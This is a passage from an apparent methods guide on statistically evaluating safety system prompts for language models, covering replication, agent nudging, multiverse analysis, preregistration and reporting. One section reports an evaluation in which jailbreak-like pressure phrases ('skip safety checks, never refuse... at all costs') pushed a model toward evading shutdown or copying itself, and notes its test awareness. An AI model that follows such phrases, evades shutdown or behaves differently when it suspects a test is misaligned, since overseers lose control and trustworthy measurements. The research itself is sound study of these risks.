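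The pooled results, with 4,500 answers per condition, are more informative. Step-by-step instructions had an average effect of about zero, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points for these models and questions. That is far below the average improvement of about 36% that Vaugrante and colleagues quote from an earlier paper.

Part of the reason may be that the control condition had changed. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it, so it was probably already working through many questions unprompted. A safety prompt can lose its effect in the same way if developers train later models to behave as intended without it.

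The original paper on emotional appeals reported a relative improvement of 115%, but it used the best of its 11 wordings for each comparison. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged that paper's own results over all the wordings, the improvement was 2.58%.

### The Wharton reports

Vaugrante and colleagues ran each question once per condition. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have since tested popular prompting advice, including step-by-step instructions, with repeated runs. Their step-by-step experiment covered eight models and 198 graduate-level science questions, with 25 runs per question and condition. For one model on those questions, random variation between runs adds a standard error of at most 1 percentage point to the average effect.

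*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that being polite sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. According to Elite Content Marketer's *Prompt Engineering Statistics*, replacing "Please" with "I order" changed accuracy on single questions by up to 60 points in either direction, but the changes cancelled out over the full set. With 25 runs per condition, however, chance alone would produce a gap of about 40 points on at least one of 198 questions if the model gets each right half the time. A team that finds a large effect in one scenario should therefore retest that scenario.

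*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that telling models to think step by step produced small average gains in those that don't reason before answering. Models built to reason gained little or nothing and took much longer. The instruction also made some answers less consistent, so models occasionally failed questions they would otherwise have got right.

The same could happen with a safety prompt. Suppose a model is unsafe in 50% of runs in one scenario and never in another, and a prompt changes both rates to 10%. The average unsafe rate falls from 25% to 10%, but the chance of at least one unsafe response in 25 runs of the second scenario rises from zero to 93%. A developer who cares about rare disasters might prefer the model without the prompt.

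The fourth report tested expert roles on six models and about 500 difficult questions. According to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, the roles did not consistently help, even when the expertise matched the subject. Models given the wrong expertise sometimes declined to answer, in a few cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. Meincke told the magazine that roles matter "less today" than people once assumed. But the 2024 replication had already found an average gain of only 1 point, so the benefit for accuracy may never have been large. The original paper on expert roles evaluated overall answer quality, which neither later experiment measured.

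### GSM-Symbolic reanalysed

A replication can also lead researchers to dismiss an effect too quickly. GSM-Symbolic, published in 2025, kept the prompt the same and tested models on 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell on the variants, and the paper concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models. For each model they fitted a logistic regression with a random intercept for every original problem, which accounts for the similarity between a problem and its variants. They found a significant drop in eight models, but in only one after correcting for the 20 tests, and they call the original conclusion premature.

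Their criticism of the sweeping claim about reasoning is fair, but the drop looks more general than the count of eight suggests. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. If the results were independent, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 25,000 experiments. They aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to be easier than their variants, every model would do worse on the variants. A single hierarchical regression on all 20 models could estimate the average drop and how much it varies between models, which 20 separate tests can't.

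A similar problem affects their explanation, which is that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. Adjusting for this made the drop nonsignificant in four of the eight models. But in one of the four, Gemma-2b, the odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, so the estimated drop was nearly as large as before. The evidence is better for Phi-2, whose 20.3-point drop became a 3.6-point gain when the prompt asked for Python code, which leaves the arithmetic to the computer.

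The rerun also shows how hard it is to test the same model twice. The original researchers did not report which checkpoints (saved versions of a model) they used, so Długosz and colleagues used the latest ones.

| Model | Original problems, 2025 → rerun | Variants, 2025 → rerun | Drop, 2025 → rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 48% → 38% | 41.1% → 33.0% | 6.9 → 5.0 points |
| Phi-2 | 53% → 60% | 41.4% → 39.7% | 11.6 → 20.3 points |

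Mistral's accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower in the rerun, but its drop was about the same size as before. Phi-2's accuracy on the variants changed less, yet its drop nearly doubled. A change in a model's overall score is therefore a poor indicator of whether an effect has replicated.

### Pressure phrases in a second test

In the scheming experiments described earlier, snippets that encouraged independence and the pursuit of goals could produce high rates of scheming. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* (2026) tried such phrases in a different evaluation, which covers behaviours that would help an agent pursue almost any goal, such as evading shutdown or copying itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview received each of 76 requests ten times in each of four conditions.

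| Base prompt | Misaligned, no pressure phrases | Misaligned, with pressure phrases | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence agent prompt | 78.4% | 55.3% | −23.2 points |
| Executive assistant at a company | 39.5% | 49.5% | +10.0 points |

The effect had the same sign in all six categories of behaviour under each base prompt, so one odd category can't explain the reversal. The write-up attributes it to the surrounding prompt, but the added text also differed between the two prompts. The text added to the executive assistant prompt told the model to achieve its task "in the long term" and to consider what its situation meant for its goals. The text added to the two-sentence prompt was much cruder, and told the model to skip safety checks, never refuse, and achieve its goal "at all costs". That passage resembles a jailbreak, and the model may have become more careful because it recognised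 it as one.

Separating the two explanations would require testing both passages under both base prompts. The same applies to safety prompts, because a team that adapts the wording to each new system prompt can't tell whether a different result comes from the wording or the surrounding text.

Evaluation awareness also complicates the comparison. The model's output mentioned a possible test in at most about 1% of runs under the two-sentence prompt. Under the assistant prompt, it did so in 42% of runs without the pressure phrases and 65% with them.

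### Nudging AI agents

Researchers have also tested whether nudges used on people affect several generations of AI agents, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game in which the player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can pay to look inside. In some rounds, the game offered one basket as the default.

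*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a purpose-built online grocery shop, where they chose one of two products in each of six categories. The shop either preselected a product or labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction. The agents used a flagship and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning switched off or set to high. Two months later, *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the shop for Jev and two other decision models, which choose an option without writing text.

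| Agents | Nudge | Target chosen without nudge | Target chosen with nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older models, basket game | Default | 33% to 58% | 89% to 100% |
| Six 2026 models, no reasoning | Default | About 50% | 92% on average |
| Six 2026 models, high reasoning | Default | About 50% | 86% on average |
| Six 2026 models, no reasoning | Satisfaction label | About 50% | 96% on average |
| Six 2026 models, high reasoning | Satisfaction label | About 50% | 98% on average |
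| Three decision models | Default | 47% to 49% | 97.5% to 99.9% |
| Three decision models | Satisfaction label | 47% to 49% | 75% to 96% |

The default effect has the same direction in every experiment. It is less clear whether agents are more easily swayed than people. In the basket game, people chose the default 88% of the time, close to the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (89% to 91%). The default was also a sensible choice because it was the basket with the most prizes, and both people and models earned more when the game offered it. All eight models followed early suggestions more often than people did, but two followed late suggestions less than half as often as people did.

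The effect of reasoning is much less consistent. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning weakens defaults and strengthens the satisfaction label. But Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 84% of defaults without reasoning and 48% with it. That drop alone would lower the six-model average by 6 points, about the whole decline in the table. The researchers note that the weakening was concentrated in the flagships, and they treat differences between model sizes as exploratory.

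Kaltenpoth and colleagues point out that decision models respond more to defaults than to the label, while LLM agents with high reasoning respond more to the label. They suggest this is because decision models don't deliberate. However, the LLM agents still responded more to the label than to defaults with reasoning switched off, so this can't be the full explanation. The two experiments also used slightly different task texts and browser software.

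### The same products across model generations

These experiments tested newer models on new tasks, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the task. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving 17 models the same pairs of products in a simulated shop. The nudges were ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!" When the two products had equal prices and ratings, the average effect of a message ranged from −5.7 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku to +62.1 in GPT-4o. The mean over the 17 models was +32 points, with a standard deviation of 22.

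The effect was positive and significant in 14 of the 17 models. One exception, GPT-4.1 Nano, nearly always chose the product it saw first, so the messages could hardly change its choice.

People took part only in the version with unequal prices and ratings, where the nudges had an effect of 9.9 points on them. Eight models responded more strongly than people did and nine less strongly, so the paper's claim that agents are more susceptible than humans on every dimension doesn't hold for nudges.

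Three generations of OpenAI models show how the effect changed over time.

| Model size | Products | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Equal price and rating | +62.1 | +57.2 | +53.3 |
| Full | Unequal | +30.7 | +30.0 | +13.4 |
| Mini | Equal price and rating | +11.8 | +41.5 | +25.2 |
| Mini | Unequal | −4.0 | +23.9 | +8.8 |

In the full-size models, the effect hardly weakened when the products were otherwise equal. When the products differed in other ways, the effect fell by more than half in GPT-5, which relied more on ratings. The mini models showed no steady trend. A team that tested only GPT-4o mini would have concluded that these messages barely work, which was not true of the next release.

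### Testing each new release

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* warns that prompts that work well with one model version may break with the next. A safety-prompt experiment therefore needs a plan for repeating it on new model versions.

The plan starts with the exact version of each model because, as Halimeh and colleagues caution, companies update models without changing their names. Where a company offers dated snapshots, the team should use them and record the full identifier, as Kaltenpoth and colleagues did with `liquid/d1-20260930`. For an open-weight model, the team should save the checkpoint. Companies eventually withdraw old snapshots, so the panel should include at least one open-weight model that the team can rerun indefinitely. If the prompt's effect in that model changes by more than chance allows, the cause must be something other than the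 model, such as the judge or the software that runs the scenarios.

Next comes a fixed core of scenarios, which the team runs on every release with the safety prompt and with the control. Old control results are no substitute for new ones, because a new model may be much safer without the prompt. Take 100 core scenarios with ten samples per prompt, and the chance variance from the earlier allocation example. The change in effect between two releases then has a standard error of

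√(2 × 3,200/1,000) = 2.5 points

so the team has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. This costs 2,000 responses per model. The core should stay private, since published scenarios can end up in training data. A few new scenarios in each round, reported separately, would reveal whether results on the core have stopped representing other requests.

Finally, the team should record a prediction before it tests the new model. A prediction interval alone is a weak test when effects vary a lot, because an interval as wide as the earlier one (−38.7 to +20.7 points) would rarely be wrong. It helps to also record a single best guess from a simple rule, such as "the same effect as in the previous model of this size".

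With products of equal price and rating, such a rule would have missed by 4.9 and 3.9 points for OpenAI's full-size models, but by 29.7 and 16.3 points for its mini models. The average of all 17 models would have been a better guess for both newer minis and a much worse one for the full-size models. A team can't know which rule suits its own prompt until it has scored both on several releases. It has to write down the guesses before testing each release, because either rule can look obvious afterwards.

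## How much do conclusions depend on the researcher's choices?

Two careful teams can analyze the same responses and report different effects, because they must make many decisions after collecting the data. Here are seven of these decisions, each with two defensible options.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Keep all | Leave out models with under 5% unsafe responses in the control |
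| Scenarios | Keep all | Leave out near-duplicates |
| Partial refusals | Count as unsafe | Count as safe |
| Judge | Judge A | Judge B |
| Threshold on the judge's five-point harm score | Unsafe from 3 | Unsafe from 4 |
| Scale | Percentage points | Log-odds |
| Average | Equal weight for each model | Equal weight for each company |

Each choice doubles the number of possible analyses, so these seven give 2⁷ = 128. Gringras's scaffold experiment had 384.

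One choice can change the conclusion. Suppose that in the earlier example with eight models, the two that got worse (+2 and +6 points) were the only ones with under 5% unsafe responses in the control. With all eight models, the average effect is −9 points and the population interval runs from −19.4 to +1.4. Without those two, the average is −13.3 points and the interval runs from −25.1 to −1.6, which excludes zero. Although excluding models with little room to improve sounds neutral, it removes harmful effects more often than helpful ones, because a model near zero can hardly change except by getting worse.

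A researcher's choices can affect the conclusions without any dishonesty. A team may run only one analysis but choose it because of how the data looked, and it would have chosen a different analysis if the data had been different. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths.

### Running every defensible analysis

A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible versions of an analysis and reports all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the method on two published studies of women's fertility. The first had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious (*p* = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues identified five choices behind that result, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, and took alternatives from the original researchers'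 other papers where they could. This gave 180 combinations, of which 60 were internally inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations did.

The analysis also identified the source of the problem, an ambiguous answer to the question about relationships. "Dating or involved with only one partner" could describe a single woman or a committed one. In the second study, the result for social attitudes was nearly always significant if the women who chose this answer counted as single and not significant if they counted as committed. No statistical method can fix this ambiguity, so the survey needs a clearer question. Similarly, if the effect of a safety prompt depended on how the team scored partial refusals, the team would need a better definition of an unsafe response.

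For a safety prompt, the procedure has six steps:

1. List the choices and the defensible options for each, with a reason for every option.
2. Remove the combinations that make no sense. If judge B labels responses only as safe or unsafe, the threshold doesn't apply to it, and the 128 analyses shrink to 96.
3. Run all the remaining analyses on the same responses.
4. Sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot them with their intervals. Under each estimate, mark the options that produced it.
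5. Compare analyses that differ in only one choice, to find which choices move the estimate.
6. Repeat everything on data with shuffled prompt labels, to see what the plot would look like if the prompt did nothing.

The plot in step 4 is called a specification curve. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced it and the shuffling test in *Specification Curve* (2015), a draft of a paper that appeared in 2020. Their main example is a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the names sound less threatening. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to test it. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. The predicted sign appeared in 1,704 of them, but only 37 were statistically significant.

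To test whether chance alone could produce 37 significant results, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and ran all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled dataset. Shuffling removed any real connection between names and deaths, yet 425 of the 500 datasets produced at least 37 significant results. The *p*-value for the whole curve is therefore 425/500, or 0.85. The evidence from a field experiment on job applications was much stronger. Employers called back applicants with distinctively Black names less often in all 90 analyses, 85 of them significantly, and shuffled data almost never produced a result like this.

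### What to shuffle

In a safety-prompt experiment, the *p*-value depends on what the team shuffles. Shuffling the labels "control" and "safety prompt" among each model's responses to each scenario tests whether the prompt has any effect on these models. In the eight-model example, the average of −9 points is more than six standard errors from zero by this test, and the *p*-value is far below one in a million.

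To test the average effect in a wider population of models, the team has to swap the two labels for a whole model at a time. The sign-flip test does this, and it gave a *p*-value of 0.094 for the same average. For the full curve, the team would run 96 analyses on each of the 256 swap patterns, or 24,576 in all. This takes computing time but no new responses, because each judge has already labelled every response. If a paper reports a curve's *p*-value without saying what was shuffled, readers can't tell which claim the test supports.

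### Choices that produce the data

Most of the seven choices concern the analysis. The others affect the data, and testing them usually requires collecting more responses or labels. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, traced where noise and bias enter tests of attacks on models and of defences against those attacks.

The first source is the choice of requests. Common sets of harmful requests have only 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 requests, without explaining how they chose them.

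A second choice is the technical setup. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B in several ways a competent researcher might have chosen, varying details such as the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests with a system prompt and on 47% without one. In a safety-prompt experiment, a control with no system prompt could therefore differ from the treatment for reasons unrelated to the safety text.

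The third source is the judge. Two popular judges scored about 5.3 million responses, and the gap between them varied by model, reaching 24%, even though all the models in that comparison derived from the same Mistral model. Switching judges could therefore change which models seem to benefit from a safety prompt, as well as the average benefit. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence.

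They also acknowledge the opposing arguments that small test sets make research cheaper and are good enough for large effects, and that machine learning has kept advancing despite flawed measurements. The second argument is true of a field over many years, in which later work can correct mistakes, but it is little help to a developer who has to decide now whether a particular prompt works.

### Conclusions from model-made labels

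Disagreement between judges matters most when it changes a conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in social science. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 language models and several wordings of the instructions. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and for about half with the smallest.

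These error rates apply to a researcher who picks a reasonable model and wording at random. One who picks them to get a particular answer can reach a wrong conclusion far more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination produced a significant effect. Where there was a true effect, at least one combination produced a significant result in the wrong direction in 68.3% of cases.

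The 31% is partly due to sorting results into significant and not significant. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses with *p*-values near 0.05, where changing a few labels can move a result across the threshold. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Better models made fewer errors, so the rate may be lower with today's judges. Deliberate selection is a danger at any threshold because it can reverse the sign of an effect.

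Baumann and colleagues also found that the design of the instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error. This small share means only that no style of instruction is reliably safe. Researchers can still easily get a desired result by rewording, because each wording they try gives them another chance to find one.

Human labels offered the best protection against false positives. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A team that uses a small human sample to correct its judge's labels should expect a similar loss of statistical power.

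### A specification curve for prompts

Crainic, Yee and Koh applied specification curves to prompts in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, for example by telling a model to answer as a Republican or a Democrat. Crainic and colleagues list the defensible ways to do this in a method called Prompt Specification Curve Analysis, which varies the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of examples. They applied it to three questions from a 2024 American election survey, with six models, 600 specifications and 2,592 cells in the full grid.

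The partisan difference had the same direction in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and 83% for the third. For gun control, the framing of the question mattered most, accounting for 16% of the variance compared with 6.5% for the model, but the model mattered most for the other two questions. A team therefore can't use results from one set of scenarios to decide which choices to ignore in another.

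The simulated partisan gaps were also much too large, at 1.7 to 2.2 times the gaps among real respondents on the well-posed questions. Nearly all the specifications gave the same direction, but the models shared an exaggeration that was exposed only by comparison with real people and would not have been exposed by any change of prompt within the grid.

Changing one feature of a prompt at a time can miss interactions between features. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) therefore varied features such as wording, answer labels and punctuation together in *DOVE*, and published more than 250 million altered prompts and model outputs. They found that adding examples to a prompt made results less sensitive to the other features. This may not hold for safety prompts, since examples had very uneven effects on safety in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

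### When the alternatives are not equal

A multiverse analysis can also hide a real effect, according to *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021). If a team makes five binary choices and one option is clearly better each time, only 1 of the 32 possible analyses (3%) uses the better option throughout. The median of all 32 then mostly reflects analyses with at least one worse option. With seven choices, the share of right analyses is under 1%.

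They demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. Combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 analyses. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% were significant, some of them in the wrong direction. A reader would probably have concluded that inflammation had no effect on depression.

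Much of the distortion came from adjusting for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression caused in the simulation. Adjusting for a shared consequence distorts the relationship between its causes. When Del Giudice and Gangestad left out fatigue and the poorer measurements, six analyses remained, all significant, with effects of 0.14 to 0.16. A second set of six, based on the mistaken assumption that fatigue was a step between inflammation and depression, gave effects around zero. Del Giudice and Gangestad's method reveals this disagreement, but a researcher would need outside knowledge to choose between the two sets because both fitted the data.

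One way to sort researchers' choices is into three types. If the options are equivalent, they belong in the same multiverse analysis. If one option is better, or if the options answer different questions, the others should be left out of that analysis. If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, the team should explore them separately.

Three of the seven choices change the question being asked. Percentage points and log-odds measure different things, weighting companies equally gives a different average from weighting models equally, and leaving out the safest models changes the population. These choices split the 96 analyses into eight questions with 12 analyses each. Even 12 may be too many. If human labels show that judge A is more accurate, eight of the 12 use the more accurate judge and the other four only add error. Some alternatives should never be included, such as the cluster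 bootstrap with eight models, whose intervals are known to be too narrow.

### Agreement is not independent evidence

Even when all the options are good, agreement among the analyses is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same data. If an unlucky sample of scenarios makes a prompt look good in one analysis, it will probably do so in the others. In the job-application experiment, all 90 analyses found an effect in the same direction, but the *p*-value for that agreement alone was 0.125. Since Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, this means that all 90 also agreed in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets.

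Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn against treating the share of analyses that support a conclusion as the probability that it is true. Gelman co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced the term "multiverse". The three consider a multiverse most useful for criticising a study and showing that it could have come out differently, and they urge researchers not to take it too seriously as a way to find the right answer. They cite two teams that built specification curves from the same three datasets on teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link between technology use and well-being was small, while the other found a substantial negative link between social media and girls' well-being.

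Other defenders accept most of the criticism but think it applies less widely. Simonsohn and colleagues had already restricted their specification curves to valid, non-redundant analyses, and they argue that a curve at least shows whether two researchers disagree about principles or only about arbitrary details. In the hurricane case, the original result did not hold under small changes that the original researchers had no obvious reason to reject, so readers could judge it without settling the larger dispute.

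*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defensible analyses from equivalent ones. An analysis is defensible if it would pass peer review on its own, and two analyses are equivalent if they measure the same thing about equally well. For example, the share of correct answers and *d′* are both defensible measures of performance, but only *d′* separates judgment from bias. Short and colleagues would keep all defensible analyses when the aim is to learn why published results disagree, and only equivalent ones when the aim is to estimate a single effect. This is a good answer to the criticism, but equivalence is still a matter of judgment, and a team that has seen the results could judge in its own favour.

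*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) points out that researchers can selectively add or omit analysis options, and proposes collecting the options from a wider group. AI agents can now do some of this work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with competing research perspectives analysed one survey dataset on immigration and support for welfare, and produced 4,392 specifications that passed a review of their methods. Such agents make a broad search easy for both honest teams and teams looking for a favourable result.

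### Which choices to average and which to display

The hierarchical model described earlier averages over wordings, while a multiverse analysis shows the result of each analysis separately. Which is appropriate depends on whether the options are a sample from a larger set that the team wants to describe.

| Choice | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Wordings and scenarios | Sample several and include them as random effects |
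| Judges of similar accuracy | Average over them and add their disagreement to the standard error |
| Exclusion rules, partial refusals, thresholds | Run each option and display the results |
| Scale, weights, population of models | Choose one in advance and report the others as answers to different questions |
| Known mistakes, such as counting cut-off responses as refusals | Correct them and leave them out |

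Messing makes a similar distinction, and reports how much the result changes with the temperature and the choice of judge. He also requires all wordings to keep the same task, answer format and scoring. A wording that changed the format would belong with the choices to display.

Treating wordings as branches of a multiverse can make chance variation look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose ten wordings all truly reduce the unsafe rate by 8 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 4. Each wording then has a 52% chance of a significant result, so typically about five of the ten would be significant. A reader might conclude that the prompt works only with the right wording. Fitting a hierarchical model would show that the differences between wordings are no larger than chance would produce.

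The opposite mistake is to average over exclusion rules. In the eight-model example, the two rules gave −9 and −13.3 points. Their average, −11.2, describes neither set of models, and more data would not make it more meaningful. Readers need both numbers and the reason they differ. Rohrer and colleagues expect multiverse analysis to lead eventually to "some sort of multilevel model" (also called a hierarchical model), but such a model makes sense only for choices whose options are interchangeable.

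### Preregistration

Preregistration means filing the planned analysis before collecting the data, so that a team can't choose its analysis to suit the results without anyone noticing. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts used for labelling, and reporting every combination tested. A team testing safety prompts should also register their wordings, the exclusion rules, the weights and the smallest effect that would matter.

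A registered choice can still be arbitrary. If a team registers one of the 96 analyses, readers know it wasn't picked for its result, but they don't know what the other 95 would have shown. Steegen and colleagues make this point about preregistration in general, and Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering all the analyses in the curve instead of just one. The team can name one main analysis in the same document, so that it has a clear answer whatever the curve looks like.

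Researchers' choices can also create a false null result. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019) warns that people who repeat an experiment have the same freedom as the original researchers, and that preregistration doesn't adequately solve the problem. For example, a team that expected a safety prompt to fail could preregister an insensitive judge or scenarios in which models are already safe without the prompt.

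Preregistration is also easier to evade in experiments on language models than in experiments on people. A clinical trial takes years, so a researcher can hardly run one in secret before registering a plan. An experiment like the GAP study costs about $120. A team could run it ten times, register a plan for the version that worked, and run that version again. The registration date would be genuine, and the final run would follow the plan exactly. Someone outside the team could prevent this by supplying new scenarios after registration, or the team could commit to testing a model that has not yet been released.

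### Held-out scenarios

A held-out set is a group of scenarios that the team doesn't use while developing the prompt and the analysis. The team can make its choices freely on the development scenarios, then run the final version once on the held-out ones. Beyer and colleagues want the makers of new test sets to define this split, which would also stop researchers from picking convenient subsets.

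Holding out half the scenarios reduces precision only a little when the conclusions are meant to apply beyond the models tested. With the variances from the allocation example, eight models and ten samples per prompt, the standard error of the average effect rises only from 4.6 points with 40 scenarios to 4.9 with 20, because most of the uncertainty comes from the models. For conclusions about those eight models alone, the standard error rises more, from 1.7 to 2.4 points.

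A held-out set gives less protection the more it is used. If a team tests a prompt on the set, dislikes the result, changes the prompt and tests again, it has begun to fit the prompt to those scenarios. After 20 rounds with prompts that have no effect, the chance of at least one significant improvement could be as high as 40%, if each round has a 2.5% chance of showing one and the rounds are independent. The team should therefore record every use of the set and replace it once the results have influenced a decision.

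Neither registering the analysis nor holding out scenarios corrects an error that affects the whole experiment. If the judge misses unsafe responses that begin with an apology, it will miss them with either method. Nor do these methods help if every scenario looks like a test, or if the panel contains only models that follow system prompts well. A team can find such errors only by checking against something outside the experiment, such as human labels, more realistic scenarios or models from other companies.

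## How should the results be reported?

In late 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore gave one model the same school mathematics test and got three different results. According to Gringras's *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the institutes traced the differences to the programs that extracted the answers and to token limits. Answer format can matter even more. Gringras reports that five models gave safe answers to 83% of BBQ questions in multiple-choice form and to 99.2% of the same questions in open-ended form. None of the major model cards (developers' reports on their own models) that he reviewed stated the answer format.

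A report on a safety-prompt experiment should contain the following, in roughly this order.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Prompts and controls | The full text of every system prompt and wording, and the number of other prompts the team tried |
| Models and settings | Dated model versions, dates of the runs, temperature, reasoning setting, token limit and answer format |
| Judge | Its version and instructions, and its agreement with people under each prompt |
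| Numbers | Models, companies, scenarios, wordings and samples, with a reason for every exclusion |
| Starting rates | Each model's unsafe rate under the control prompt |
| Effect in each model | The estimate and its interval, before and after partial pooling |
| Spread | τ and its interval |
| Average | The estimate, its interval, and the models and scenarios it covers |
| New model | The prediction interval |
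| Side effects | The change in each model's refusals of harmless requests |
| Raw data | Every response with its label, model, scenario, prompt and sample number |

Publishing the raw responses lets other people find mistakes that don't show up in summary figures. An error in Gringras's answer-extraction program produced a false gap of 48 points on one test set, and the scores looked normal until he compared them with the responses. Some responses, such as working instructions for a weapon, are too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in developers' model reports, recommends giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

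The team should also disclose its ties to the companies whose models it tests. Gringras built his software with Claude Opus 4.6, which then got the highest safety scores of the six models he tested. He disclosed this, and his conclusions didn't change when he repeated the analysis without Opus.

### The main figure

The most useful single figure shows each model's effect on its own line, with the average and the prediction interval below. In this rough version for the eight-model example, each character covers 2 percentage points and the vertical line marks zero.

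```
                -40      -20        0        +20
Model A   -30    ----o----          |
Model B   -22        ----o----      |
Model C   -15            ---o----   |
Model D    -8               ----o---|
Model E    -4                 ----o-|--
Model F    -1                   ---o|---
Model G    +2                    ---|o----
Model H    +6                      -|--o----

Average    -9             =====o====|=
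New model  -9    ==============o====|==========
```

The "Average" line shows the interval for the population average, and the line below it shows the prediction interval. A published version should print each model's two unsafe rates next to its name, since a one-point drop is a fifth of a 5% rate but only a fiftieth of a 50% rate. It should sort the models by effect, or group them by company if the report makes a claim about companies. A second panel with the same rows can show the change in refusals of harmless requests.

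Three models account for most of the improvement. This is the most important feature of these data, and a bar chart showing only the average would hide it.

### Two summaries of the same results

Here is a poor summary of the example:

> We tested a safety prompt on eight language models. It reduced unsafe responses by 9 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 12, *p* < 0.001). Safety prompts make language models safer.

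Every number in it is correct. But the last sentence is about language models in general, while the interval and the *p*-value describe only the average over these eight. It is also about safety prompts in general, although only one was tested. Readers would also assume that the typical model improved by about 9 points, although only one of the eight came close to that.

A better summary is longer:

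> Adding this prompt changed the unsafe-response rate by −30 to +6 percentage points across eight models. The average change in these models was −9 points (95% interval −11.8 to −6.2). If they are a fair sample of similar models, the average change across all such models is between −19.4 and +1.4 points, and the change in a single new model is between −38.7 and +20.7 points. The rate clearly fell in four models. It rose in two, but chance could explain both increases. Developers should test the prompt on their own model before using it.

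The first two sentences describe the experiment's results. The third generalises from them and includes the assumption this requires. The fourth and fifth are about individual models, and "clearly" means that the interval excludes zero. A real summary would also report the change in refusals of harmless requests.

### The share of models made worse

Two of the eight models had higher unsafe rates with the prompt. For the wider population, a normal distribution with an average of −9 and a τ of 11.8 gives

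share made worse = 1 − Φ(9 / 11.8) ≈ 22%

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The earlier figure of 25% for the next model is slightly higher because it also allows for error in the estimated average and spread.

The 22% is imprecise because it comes from eight models. The 95% interval for τ runs from about 7 to 25 points, and across that range, with the average fixed at −9, the share of models made worse goes from 11% to 36%. Fixing τ instead and varying the average across its own interval gives 5% to 55%. Counting the models that got worse avoids assuming a normal distribution but is no more precise, since two out of eight has an interval of 3% to 65%, even if both increases are real.

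The shape of the distribution affects the estimated share of models made much worse more than the share made worse at all. Suppose the population contains two groups like those described earlier, with three eighths of the models averaging −22.3 points and the rest −1, and a τ of 4.7 within each. The share made worse is then 26%, close to the earlier 22%, but the share made worse by more than 10 points falls from 5% to under 1%. Eight results are too few to show which distribution is right, so a report that gives the 22% should also give the range and state which distribution it assumes.

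### Showing that an effect is negligible

A nonsignificant result isn't enough to show that a prompt makes no important difference, for example to how often models refuse harmless requests.

An equivalence test starts with a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The team has to choose the margin before seeing the data, since it could otherwise widen it until the result passed. The team then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to check that the effect is above the lower margin and below the upper one. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies inside the margins.

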